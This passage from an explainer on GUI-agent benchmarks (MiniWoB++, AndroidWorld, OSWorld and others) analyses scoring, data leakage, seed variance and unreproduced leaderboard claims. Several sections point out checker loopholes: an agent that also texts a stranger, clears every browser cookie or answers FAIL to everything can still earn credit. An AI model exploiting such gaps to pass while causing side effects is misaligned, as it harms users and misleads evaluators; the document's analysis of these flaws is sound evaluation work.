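| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5% | 70.4% |

Training raised the student's score by 37.7 points on held-out goals from familiar tasks and by 26.9 points on held-out tasks, so about 70% of the gain carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The final scores make the transfer look more complete than it was. The student finished only 3.9 points lower on the held-out tasks, but it had scored 6.9 points higher on them before training. For a second student, Qwen 2.5 7B, the gains were 32.2 and 24.5 points.

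Scores on the held-out goals may also be slightly inflated, because Vattikonda and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its performance on those goals. The published standard errors for the student models are about two points, so the 3.9-point gap could partly be noise.

A bigger problem is that nine of the 23 "unseen" test tasks have a close relative in the training set. For instance, the student trained on form-sequence and form-sequence-2 and was then tested on form-sequence-3. It also trained on a version of click-collapsible that differs from the test version only in having no animation. Other test tasks, such as buying a stock below a given price, have no obvious counterpart in training. The published average includes both kinds of task, so transfer to a new kind of task could be smaller than 26.9 points.

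The researchers ran the same training on WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks in business software. The final student completed 28.8% of held-out tasks, compared with 44.0% for its teacher and 70.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap was evidently much easier to close on MiniWoB++, where the same student had roughly matched its teacher and come within about seven points of Claude.

### Joining tasks that a model can already do

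Furuta and colleagues tested generalisation in another way. Their benchmark, CompWoB, combines two to eight MiniWoB tasks on one page or across several pages. An instruction might ask the model to tick certain boxes, then enter a password, then close a dialog box. Most of the 50 combined tasks have just two parts, and existing agents could already do each part fairly reliably.

The agents received no examples of the combined tasks. The prompted agents used GPT-3.5 with worked examples from the separate tasks, and the fine-tuned models were trained only on those tasks. Each agent made 100 attempts at every combined task.

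| Agents | Separate tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, reverse-order instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted (average) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned (average) | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

Some drop was inevitable, because an agent has to get every part of a combined task right. If it succeeds at each part with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a task of *n* parts with probability *p*ⁿ. For the prompted agents, the expected score is about 88% on two-part tasks (0.94²) and about 61% even on eight-part tasks (0.94⁸). They scored only 24.9%, so combining the parts must itself have caused most of the failures. For the fine-tuned models, the expected score on two-part tasks is about 73% (0.854²), and their actual 54.8% is much closer to the expected score for a mix of tasks with two, three or more parts.

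The records of failed attempts partly show what went wrong. Prompted agents skipped steps in the middle of long instructions, confused clicking with typing, or named elements that weren't there. Their worked examples also fitted the combined pages less well than the separate ones. Part of the drop therefore comes from losing tailored examples, which agents wouldn't have for a user's own requests either.

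A better language model recovered much of the loss. RCI, a prompted agent that criticises and revises its own plans, went from 28.7% with GPT-3.5 to 56.0% with GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, so the 24.9% is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

The reversed instructions require the same actions but mention them in a different order, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The fine-tuned models lost 23.8 points on these and the prompted agents 6.9, although the prompted agents started with lower scores. On the normal instructions, the best fine-tuned model, HTML-T5++, scored 61.5%, just above RCI with GPT-4. On the reversed ones, RCI with GPT-4 scored 43.5%, well above the fine-tuned average of 31.0%. Furuta and colleagues suggest that understanding a complicated instruction may depend on general language ability, which training on simple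 left-to-right commands does little to improve.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

Even when two papers use the same protocol, they may not use the same tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Environments List* divides the tasks into groups:

| Group | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Original MiniWoB tasks | 77 |
| Tasks added by MiniWoB++ | 12 |
| Formerly hidden test tasks | 18 |
| Easier versions for debugging | 12 |
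| Versions without animation delays | 6 |
| **Total** | **125** |

Three flight-booking tasks bring the total from 125 to 128. The list leaves out five more tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with the mouse, because they require waiting for events. Some of the 125 tasks are also similar to each other. Ten use the same toy email inbox, and 18 are easier or animation-free copies of other tasks.

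Most researchers have tested on only part of this collection, usually the tasks their agent could handle. Liu and colleagues kept 40 of the 80 original tasks that were public at the time, dropping those that needed anything beyond clicking and copying text from the instruction. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) leaves out every task that involves typing.

| Work | Tasks | What the model receives |
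|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 40 original tasks, plus new ones | Page code |
| Humphreys and colleagues | 104 | Screenshot and page code |
| *SeeClick* | 35 or 45, depending on the comparison | Screenshot |
| Furuta and colleagues | 56 | Page code (most agents) |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | 99 for training, 23 for testing | Page code |
| EvalScope | 125 | Screenshot and accessibility tree |

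The choice of tasks can affect a MiniWoB++ score as much as a new model can. SeeClick scored 67.0% on 35 tasks and 73.6% on 45. *SeeClick* reports both scores because earlier papers had used different sets of tasks, and a fair comparison had to use only the tasks they shared.

Researchers can also introduce mistakes when they copy scores from one paper to another. *ShowUI* lists an earlier model, Pix2Act, at 55.2% on the 35 tasks, while *SeeClick* lists it at 64.6% on the same set. In *SeeClick*, 55.2% is the score of a different model, which reads HTML and was tested on the 45 tasks.

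The form of the input changes how hard a task is. A model that works from screenshots has to locate a button and give its coordinates, while one that works from the page's code can refer to the button by number and the harness will find it. The Farama Foundation's *Javascript API* includes a command that clicks an element even if it is out of view, so a model using it doesn't have to scroll as a person would. Some harnesses also pick out the important words of the instruction, such as the name to type into a field, and pass them to the model separately. Humphreys and colleagues gave their agent these words, as earlier studies had done, but found that the agent could still beat previous results without them.

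Scoring rules also differ. EvalScope counts any positive reward as a success, so a partly correct answer could pass on a page that gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues turned partial credit off. EvalScope's full protocol uses five seeds per task, but the default is one, and according to EvalScope, one-seed and five-seed results should not be compared.

Researchers don't agree on which MiniWoB++ tasks to hold out from training. A sample record from EvalScope lists ascending-numbers, in which the model clicks numbers from lowest to highest, in the test set of BrowserGym, a common program for running web benchmarks. Vattikonda and colleagues also used BrowserGym but put this task in their training set. If someone later evaluated their student model on BrowserGym's test set, at least that task would be wrongly labeled "unseen".

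Rawles and colleagues included an Android version of MiniWoB++, called MobileMiniWoB++, with their AndroidWorld benchmark. Its 92 tasks run inside an app on the emulated phone. They dropped tasks that didn't work properly there, including some that involve dragging, because a drag could scroll the page instead of moving the object. They also dropped the moving-circle task. Date fields open Android's own date picker instead of the control used on the desktop page. The best result in their experiments was 67.7%, from an agent called M3A running GPT-4 Turbo, with no training on the tasks. This score isn't comparable with the fine-tuned ShowUI's 71.5%, which was measured on 35 tasks in a desktop browser.

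### What the benchmark is still good for

MiniWoB++ is still in use. Its entry in the AI Alliance's registry of agent benchmarks, *MiniWob++*, lists it as active with 125 tasks. It is free, runs on an ordinary computer and needs no accounts. Furuta and colleagues report that an attempt takes 3.6 steps on average. Reloading the page is usually enough to reset a task.

This makes it well suited to experiments on training. Vattikonda and colleagues compared 1,370 training configurations, which would have taken far more computation on a full phone or desktop. They also had an exact reward for every attempt, and reinforcement learning needs many such rewards. Results on held-out tasks are more useful for this purpose, provided the researchers keep tasks that closely resemble the test tasks out of training.

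The benchmark can also reveal specific weaknesses. If a model fails choose-date on every seed but passes the other form-filling tasks, its developer knows to check how the model handles calendars, or to check the step budget.

MiniWoB++ is much less useful for ranking strong models. By 2023, prompted and fine-tuned agents had passed the human average on the 56 tasks that many papers used, leaving little room for later models to improve. The pages and their code have also been public for years, so a model's general training data may include the tasks or published solutions to them, even if its developer believes the test is zero-shot.

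A high score is also weak evidence that a model can handle longer tasks. Almost everything that matters in a MiniWoB++ task is on one small page, and one attempt isn't supposed to affect the next. On a phone, much more of the state is hidden from the model.

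## A live Android phone: AndroidWorld

AndroidWorld tests models in 20 working apps on an emulated Pixel 6, where the effects of a model's actions remain after it moves to another screen. For example, a sent message stays in the message history, and a changed setting stays changed. When Rawles and colleagues at Google introduced the benchmark in 2024, their best agent scored 30.6% and people scored 80.0%. By November 2026, five developers were reporting 100%.

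### From template to verdict

AndroidWorld has 116 task templates. One reads "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}", and a random seed determines what goes in the blanks. Rawles and colleagues give simplified code for this task, which works as follows:

1. The code draws a phone number and a message at random, using the seed.
2. It empties the phone's message database, so that an old message can't count.
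3. The agent works on the phone until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
4. The checker looks in the message database for the right text sent to the right number. It returns 1 if the message is there and 0 if it isn't.
5. The code empties the database again, ready for the next task.

The checker reads the messaging app's own message database through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives access to a phone's files, settings and app data. The simplified code checks only whether the right message exists, so an agent that also texted a stranger would pass.

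Other checkers look in different places:

| Task | Step budget | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Bluetooth off | 10 | System setting |
| Set a timer without starting it | 10 | Elements on the screen |
| Count this week's activities in a sports tracker | 10 | The agent's answer |
| Add one expense | 12 | App database |
| Merge three notes into one | 78 | File |
| Save a map track with given waypoints | 120 | File |

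The step budgets are about twice the number of steps that human annotators needed.

Many tasks also need data on the phone before the agent starts. If the agent has to delete certain calendar events, the set-up code adds those events and some others that should stay. If the agent has to answer a question, the code fills the app with random entries and works out the answer from them, for instance by counting or adding. It leaves out any entry that would make a different answer correct.

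### A checker that gives half credit

Some tasks combine two goals. One asks the agent to create a note in Markor, a note-taking app, and then send the whole note to a phone number by text message. Its checker calculates

score = (note exists + message exists) / 2

where each term is 1 if that check succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the note should contain the words "Buy milk". An agent that saves the note but runs out of steps before sending it scores 0.5. An agent that types "Buy milk" straight into a text message, without ever creating the note, also scores 0.5.

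Half credit lets developers see progress on tasks their agent can't yet finish, but it also means an AndroidWorld average isn't always the share of tasks completed. The 30.6% from 2024 seems to include half credit, since 35 tasks out of 116 would be 30.2% and 36 would be 31.0%, while 35.5 gives 30.6%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) instead treats any score of 0.5 or less as a failure, so the same attempts could average slightly lower under that rule.

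### What stays fixed, and what that leaves out

Every task starts on Android 13, with the same version of each app and the clock set to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023. The clock matters because some instructions refer to "tomorrow" or "this week". Favreau and colleagues ran most of their tests on cloud emulators whose clocks they couldn't change, so they had to move 11 date-dependent tasks to physical phones.

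To keep this control, Rawles and colleagues included only apps that work without a login and store their data on the phone, where a checker can read it. Most come from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source software, and the rest come with Android. A calendar, the Settings app, Markor and a recipe app each appear in 13 to 17 tasks. Most commercial apps for shopping, banking, travel and social media are missing.

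Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps are often harder to operate than popular ones, which tend to have more polished interfaces and more shortcuts. If so, agents that score high on AndroidWorld should also do well on commercial apps. Later tests on such apps, described below, give little support for this.

### The 2024 baseline

Rawles and colleagues built a zero-shot agent called M3A (Multimodal Autonomous Agent for Android) to try out the benchmark. At each step, a language model receives the instruction and a list of the elements on the screen, and chooses an action. The model then compares the screen before and after the action and writes a short summary, including whether the action seemed to work. The agent uses these summaries as its memory for the rest of the task.

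| Agent, using GPT-4 Turbo | AndroidWorld score |
|---|---|
| M3A, element list only | 30.6% |
| M3A, element list and labelled screenshot | 25.4% |
| M3A without the written guidelines or summaries | 19.8% |
| SeeAct, a web agent adapted for Android | 15.5% |

These results are now of historical interest. M3A failed some tasks because it lacked knowledge of how an app works. When asked to delete all the notes in Markor, it repeatedly searched for a "delete all" button that didn't exist and never tried deleting them one by one. It failed others because its taps were imprecise. When it had to add a line at the top of a note, it tapped the middle of the text field, which put the cursor at the end.

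The human score of 80.0% comes from two software engineers, who had one attempt at each task on an emulator. Most of their errors were misread instructions or small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension, and a few came from unfamiliar apps. They would probably have scored higher with practice, and two engineers can't tell us much about how an average phone user would do.

### How much the seed matters

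Rawles and colleagues obtained the 30.6% with a single seed. When they ran M3A again with three seeds, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, averaging 29.0%. The best and worst seeds differ by 6.9 points, or about eight tasks.

To find out why, they chose five tasks: editing a note, adding an expense, deleting a calendar event, deleting a file and counting sports activities. M3A attempted each task 20 times with fixed parameters and 20 times with parameters that changed between attempts.

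With the parameters fixed, M3A failed every attempt at adding an expense or editing a note, and rarely managed the two deletion tasks. When the parameters changed between attempts, it succeeded fairly often at adding an expense and editing a note, and the difference was statistically significant for both. The fixed-parameter results alone would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't add an expense.

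The expense form explains one of these results. Its categories are in a row that scrolls sideways, and "Housing" and "Social" are visible at first but "Food" is off the screen. M3A did not recognize that the row scrolls, so it could add a housing expense but not a food expense. If half of the categories were visible, an agent like this would fail every time or could succeed every time on any single seed, although its success rate across all categories would be at most 50%.

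Results on the note-editing task varied for a similar reason. Depending on the seed, the agent must either add a line at the top or bottom of the note or replace the text by pressing and holding, selecting, deleting and then typing.

The seed didn't account for all of the variation. M3A's results differed between some attempts with identical parameters, even with the model's temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make its output as repeatable as possible. The researchers recommend reporting the average over several seeds.

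M3A scored 28.4% on an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12, which is within the range of scores from the three seeds. The different screen and system version therefore had no clear effect, but a single run could easily miss a difference of a few points.

### Scores in 2026

Other agents soon beat M3A's score. *K²-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had reached 76.7% by August 2025, then the highest score on the public leaderboard among agents using only screenshots and openly available models. In October 2025, a company called AGI reported 97.4% for its agent, AGI-0, well above the human score.

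Favreau and colleagues list five agents with 100% on the leaderboard as of 9 November 2026: FluizAI, Kirk Engine, MobileRun, AGI-0 and agent-qa. The developers ran these tests themselves, with one attempt per task. According to a note on the leaderboard, AGI-0's models had been trained on AndroidWorld tasks, so its result is a fine-tuned score, while M3A's was zero-shot.

Favreau and colleagues describe their own tests in much more detail. Their agent, Minitap, divides the work among five language-model agents, including one that plans, one that decides what to do next and one that carries out the decisions. They tested three versions, all with the same model making the decisions:

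| Version | Average score | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One model doing everything | 44.0% | 30 and 31 |
| First version of Minitap | 83.2% | 30 and 31 |
| Final version of Minitap | 98.0% | 71, 72 and 73 |

The average therefore rose by 54 points without a better decision-making model. Most of the rise came from the software around the model, although the final version also ran on different seeds.

The final version solved every task at least once in three runs (a pass@3 of 100%) and 94.0% of tasks in all three (pass^3). In a table, Favreau and colleagues compare their 100% pass@3 with the leaderboard's single-attempt scores, but the 98.0% average is the fairer comparison.

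Their seed policy was stricter than running the benchmark several times. They developed the agent on seeds 30, 31 and 40 to 49, and announced in advance that they would use seeds 71 to 73 for the final test. This stops an agent from passing only because its developers fixed a problem with one particular phone number or calendar event. By their count, the test seeds changed the details of 92 of the 116 tasks. Some tasks, such as turning Bluetooth off, have no details to change.

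Minitap's step budget was far looser than the original one, allowing up to an hour and 1,500 internal steps per task. These steps include planning and checking as well as taps, so they aren't directly comparable with AndroidWorld's limits. For the first version, the researchers also counted actions on the phone itself. They found that 18.1% of its successful runs took more actions than the standard budget allows and would have failed under the normal rules.

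Other researchers have retested several leading agents, and most scored much lower than their developers had reported. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran many models and agents in one set-up for *AndroidFlux*. *Coati* (2026) introduces an agent of the same name, which averaged 86.5% over three trials, and compares it with three rivals under the same conditions.

| Agent or model | Developer's score | Lim and colleagues | *Coati* |
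|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 100% | 81.9% | |
| Artemis | 99.1% | | 77.6% |
| FinalRun | 97.4% | 71.6% | 59.9% |
| Midscene | 93.1% | | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | 54.3% | |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 66.4% | |

The developers' scores could still be accurate despite these gaps. MobileRun's developers got 100% with GPT-6 Astra, while Lim and colleagues ran it with Gemini Flash 3.0, an older model. The *Coati* comparison also restricted how the agents could control the phone, although Artemis did no better when it was allowed to use the Android Debug Bridge. Qwen3.8-27B's drop of almost 28 points is harder to explain this way, because the model is the same in both columns. Someone who installs one of these agents with a different model or set-up shouldn't expect to get the leaderboard score.

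### What a score near 100% means

The best agents can now complete nearly all AndroidWorld tasks, including the long tasks and precise text editing that M3A failed at. The benchmark is therefore of little use for ranking them. An agent that scores 97.4% has failed only three tasks, and some of those failures could be due to a faulty checker.

A score above 80% doesn't show as clearly as it seems to that agents are better than people at using phones. The two engineers saw each task once, while Favreau and colleagues took their agent through 27 rounds of changes on the same 116 templates before their final test. Some changes added rules that apply only to instructions with certain wording, such as a request to delete something. The final test had held-out goals but no held-out tasks, as those terms are used for MiniWoB++. The final version scored only about 71% on MobileMiniWoB++, which they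 never used during development.

Scores can also fall sharply in other apps. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) compares results on AndroidWorld with results on HyMobileWorld, a set of tasks on physical phones in everyday Chinese use:

| Model | AndroidWorld | HyMobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | 42.0% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 A3B | 77.6% | 9.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5% | 44.7% |

UI-Venus beat Seed 2.0 Pro by six points on AndroidWorld, but on the physical phones it completed less than a quarter as many tasks. HyMobileAgent's score on HyMobileWorld may overstate its ability, because its developers created that benchmark, but this doesn't explain why UI-Venus fell so far behind Seed 2.0 Pro. The reversal suggests that AndroidWorld scores can be a poor guide to which of two models is better.

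AndroidWorld also starts every task from a clean state, so an agent that rarely makes mistakes may get a high score without being good at fixing them. Lim and colleagues tested this by replaying another agent's attempt up to its first mistake, then letting a new agent take over without telling it that anything had gone wrong. Across 312 such cases, MobileRun's completion rate fell to 67.0%, from 79.8% when it started the same tasks from the beginning. FinalRun's fell to 39.1%, from 68.3%. Both agents used the same language model, and they were only 11.5 points apart when they started from the beginning.

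*AndroidReality* (2026) keeps AndroidWorld's tasks and checkers but disturbs the phone's state, the agent's actions and the phone's responses. Favreau and colleagues report large weaknesses that didn't show up in scores on the undisturbed tasks.

A pass doesn't prove that an agent can use a touchscreen, because most of AndroidWorld's checkers check only the result. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents that control the phone by typing commands and never look at the screen. The best of them, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, averaged 71.8% over three seeds, more than any of the three screen-based models tested alongside it. This is fine for a user who just wants the event in the calendar, but the score measures how well a model operates interfaces only if the harness makes the model use one.

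### MobileWorld and AndroidDaily

Researchers have responded to these problems with harder benchmarks. *MobileWorld* (2025) has 201 tasks in 20 apps that average 27.8 steps each. Favreau and colleagues note that 62.2% of the tasks involve more than one app. The benchmark also includes apps that depend on a server, such as messaging apps. The researchers run these servers themselves, so they can reset the data before each attempt and check it afterwards.

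MobileWorld has two kinds of task that AndroidWorld lacks. In one, the agent has to communicate with the user during the task. In the other, about a fifth of the benchmark, it has to use both the phone's screen and external tools, which it calls through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol. In the original tests, most models that operated the phone without a larger agent system around them scored below 10% on the user-communication tasks and close to zero on the external-tool tasks. The best agent system scored 51.7% overall.

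The MobileWorld tasks that need only the screen already look much easier than they did. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model with a budget of 50 steps. The best earlier model built specifically for operating interfaces scored 43.9%. Doubling the budget to 100 steps raised the new model's score to 85.5%, so running out of steps explains only a few of its failures. These results leave out the tasks that need external tools, where early models did worst.

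AndroidDaily has 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps, which Sui and colleagues chose by how often people download and use them. Some instructions are precise, such as to order a certain type of car from one place to another, and others are as vague as "play something funny". Almost two-thirds of the tasks have at least three conditions to meet.

No database check can decide whether a video was funny. Sui and colleagues therefore wrote guidelines for each task, which cover three things:

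- what the agent has to do, such as finding the right product
- how good its output has to be, if it writes a summary or a recommendation
- what it must not do, such as paying for an order that the user only wanted to preview

AndroidDaily's AI judge goes through the screenshots from the whole attempt and collects evidence for each point. It needs the earlier screens because important information, such as a price, may appear only briefly. It then decides whether the attempt passed and, if not, where it went wrong. This lets AndroidDaily penalise a harmful extra action, which AndroidWorld's text-message checker would miss.

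The best model in the original tests completed 62.0% of the tasks. Slow models had trouble on these apps because the screen could change before they tapped. Other models got stuck repeating the same actions.

The AI judge disagreed with human evaluators on about one verdict in eight, so the best model's 62.0% is less certain than a score from a database check. If they disagreed at the same rate on this model, and always in the same direction, human evaluators could have scored it as low as 49% or as high as 75%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true figure is probably closer to 62%. Even so, small differences between models on AndroidDaily don't mean much unless people have checked the verdicts.

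## A live desktop: OSWorld

OSWorld tests models on a desktop computer instead of a phone, and one task can involve several windows, a folder of files and a complicated program such as a spreadsheet editor. When Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the best model scored 12.24% and students scored 72.36%. By August 2026, the best single model had reached 86.0%, and a system that combines several components had reached 90.2%.

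### What the desktop contains

The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The harness can save the machine's complete state and restore it later, so a file that an agent deletes in one task is back for the next. The software includes the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC video player, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code and the LibreOffice suite. In 101 of the tasks, the agent has to use more than one program.

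Nine of the researchers, all computer science students, took most of their task ideas from forums, tutorials and how-to videos. They spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark, or nearly five hours per task. Xie and colleagues wanted many tasks to begin in the middle of someone's work, as real requests often do, so the set-up code may open a half-finished document or rearrange the windows before the agent starts. The benchmark has 302 different starting states.

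The agent's mouse and keyboard commands include dragging, right-clicking, key combinations, and holding down Ctrl while clicking several items. The agent can also issue WAIT when a program needs time to respond.

On the project's official site, Xie and colleagues let testers leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, which may fail to load if the machine's network address changes. Leaving them out has little effect on the score. An agent that scores 86.0% on the other 361 tasks would score between about 84% and 86% on all 369, depending on how many of the eight it passed.

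### From a folder of receipts to a verdict

In one example from Xie and colleagues, the agent has to enter a user's latest expenses in a bookkeeping spreadsheet, using a folder of receipts. The task goes as follows:

1. The harness starts the virtual machine, downloads a spreadsheet and several images of receipts to it, and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc.
2. The agent opens the receipts, reads them and types the transactions into the sheet. It can do this in any order.
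3. When the agent issues DONE or runs out of steps, the harness brings the spreadsheet's window to the front. In some tasks it also saves the agent's work at this point.
4. The harness copies the finished spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and downloads a correct version prepared by the researchers.
5. A function called `compare_table` compares chosen cells in the two files and returns the score.

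OSWorld has 134 such checking functions, and each task supplies its own parameters, such as which cells to compare. Some functions read files, while others read a program's settings or the screen. When the task is to add recipients to a draft email, for example, the function looks for the right addresses in the accessibility tree of the Thunderbird window.

As on AndroidWorld, a checker can miss unwanted side effects. Another task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies. The simplified code for its checker fetches the browser's cookies and tests whether those from amazon.com are gone. An agent that cleared every cookie would pass that test, although the user would have to log back in to many other websites.

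### Tasks with no solution

Thirty of the tasks are impossible because they require features that the software no longer has, or that it never had but a forum user thought existed. The agent passes these tasks by issuing FAIL, but it gets zero if it issues FAIL on a task that can be done.

These tasks are useful because an agent that can't recognise an impossible request may waste an hour on it or change settings at random. But an agent that gives up because it can't find the right menu gets the same credit from the checker as one that works out that the feature doesn't exist.

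Because of the impossible tasks, a program that answered FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would score 8.1%. In the original experiments, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored lower than that.

### What the students' score measures

The human score of 72.36% comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or the software. Their median time per task was 112 seconds, although many tasks took 15 minutes or longer. The same kind of test on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, gave a median of 35 seconds and a success rate of about 88%. The students did about equally well with every type of software on OSWorld, scoring between 70.5% and 75.0%.

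This is a reasonable standard for a capable person using an unfamiliar program, but a low one for someone who edits spreadsheets every day. In *OSWORLD-HUMAN* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026), two graduate students worked out a solution to every task, often from the forum post or tutorial that had inspired the task. They then carried out the solutions by hand in the virtual machine and passed all 369. So the first group of students probably failed tasks mostly because they didn't know the software.

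Models may have an advantage over the students because many of the tutorials and forum posts behind the tasks are public. A model may have read the solution during training, while the students had to find it by exploring. A model that beats the students' 72.36% has done better than newcomers, which is a much weaker result than matching an expert.

The students also took the original version of the test, but since July 2025 agents have usually been tested on a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. Developers still compare the agents' scores with the 2024 human figure.

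### Scores since 2024

GPT-4 had the highest score in the original OSWorld tests, 12.24%, using the accessibility tree as text and no screenshots. The best model that worked only from screenshots, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, scored 5.80%. Both were limited to 15 steps per task. No model scored above 8% on tasks that required several programs.

The early agents also did worse when the starting screen was rearranged or cluttered. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their agent did well, with a success rate of 50.79%, and moved the window, shrank it, or covered the screen with unrelated programs before the agent started. Success on the same tasks fell as low as 15.04%. The agents could switch between windows but didn't maximise a small one.

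Later scores are easier to compare because the OSWorld team maintains an official list. Developers can have the team run their agent or, if the team trusts their institution, send in records of their own runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces this list up to 7 August 2026. The table shows the highest scores at five points in time. The single models in the table work from screenshots alone and act only through the mouse and keyboard.

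| By the end of | Best single model | Best multi-component system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4: 43.9% | CoACT-1: 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5: 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5: 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3: 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78.3% |
| 7 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent: 90.2% |

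Multi-component systems passed the students' score in December 2025, and single models passed it in April 2026. Scores have risen even more since 2024 among models that see only screenshots, from 5.8% to 86.0%. Some of this growth comes from looser conditions, since most recent entries allow 100 steps.

The two columns measure different things. Agent S3 scored 72.6% by attempting each task ten times and choosing one of the attempts. With a single attempt, it averaged 66.0%. Ten attempts are easy to run on virtual machines, which can all start from the same snapshot, but not on a user's own computer.

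Many multi-component systems can run code as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, one such system. A short program can fill a spreadsheet column more reliably than a long series of clicks, so some of the 9.4-point gain may come from running code rather than from operating the interface. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which holds the record, can also run code. The 86.0% is therefore a better measure of how well a model uses a screen.

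Developers' own figures agree closely with the official ones. Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, an average of five runs on 361 tasks according to Steel.dev, a site that collects such results. The official 86.0% comes from one run, so the one-point difference is probably noise. The highest single-model score reported by a developer by September 2026 seems to be 86.1%, the top of a range cited in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026).

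Progress on the benchmark has slowed as scores have risen. A table in the trade magazine R&D World (2026) lists 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 did better on both software-repair tests in the same table. Developers have started to use a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI published a score on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, but none on the original benchmark.

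### How many steps a task needs

A pass counts the same in these scores whether the agent took five steps or ninety. To measure the difference, Abhyankar and colleagues used their hand-made solutions to estimate the fewest actions each task requires. They also counted groups of actions that an agent could plan from a single screenshot. For instance, clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter are three actions but one group.

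| Software | Average minimum actions | Average minimum groups |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Operating system tools | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.2 | 4.5 |

Most OSWorld tasks are therefore short for someone who knows what to do. Spreadsheet tasks take the most actions, but many of those actions can go into one group because the relevant cells are all visible at once.

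The researchers combined success and efficiency into a weighted efficiency score (WES). For each of *n* tasks, let *r* be 1 if the agent passed and 0 if it failed, *h* the minimum number of steps and *a* the number the agent took. The first part of the score is

WES⁺ = (1/*n*) Σ *r* · (*h*/*a*)

A pass in twice the minimum number of steps therefore counts as half a pass. The second part penalises agents that take a long time to fail. If *f* is the average number of steps on failed tasks and *S* is the step budget, then

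WES = WES⁺ · (1 − *f*/*S*)

Suppose an agent passes 40% of its tasks, always in twice the minimum number of steps, and uses half its budget on average when it fails. WES⁺ is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and WES is 20% × 0.5 = 10%.

Abhyankar and colleagues calculated this score for 16 agents. The most successful, a 2025 system that paired Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4% but a WES of 15.6%, or 9.6% when the minimum was counted in groups.

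They conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but the score doesn't support this. Those figures come from dividing 41.4 by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they include the penalty for slow failures. In the example above, the same division gives 4, although the agent took only twice as many steps as it needed on the tasks it passed.

The penalty can also produce odd rankings. GPT-4o, using screenshots and the accessibility tree, had a slightly higher WES than InfantAgent (8.5% versus 8.4%), even though it completed 10.9% of tasks and InfantAgent completed 35.0%. WES helps show how much effort an agent wastes, but it can't replace the success rate.

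### Where the time went in 2025

Abhyankar and colleagues also timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks. Both used a large model to plan each step and a smaller one to find the right place on the screen. Agent S2 then used the large model to reflect on the result, while GTA1 used it to generate several plans and judge which was best.

These calls to the large model took 76% to 96% of Agent S2's time, depending on the software, and more than 90% of GTA1's. Clicking, typing and taking screenshots together took only a few per cent. The calls also became slower during an attempt because each included the history of all previous steps, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

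One OSWorld task is to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 completed it in 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 needed 54 steps and almost twice as long. Both attempts count as complete successes.

A failing score also doesn't show which part of the agent went wrong. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, its planner correctly chose to scroll through a list in the settings, but the smaller model kept selecting a point near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated this mistake for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47, and eventually ran out of steps. A better planner wouldn't have helped, because the plan was already correct.

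Dong's OSWorld-Pro provides another way to examine attempts. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI models to judge which ones the agent achieved. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower subgoal score is surprising because partial credit usually raises a score. The tasks aren't exactly the same, which may explain some of the difference. Agents may also sometimes reach the right result without going through the expected subgoals. If so, OSWorld-Pro has a milder version of the problem with matching steps to recorded demonstrations, where a valid alternative route counts as an error.

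### How fast agents are now

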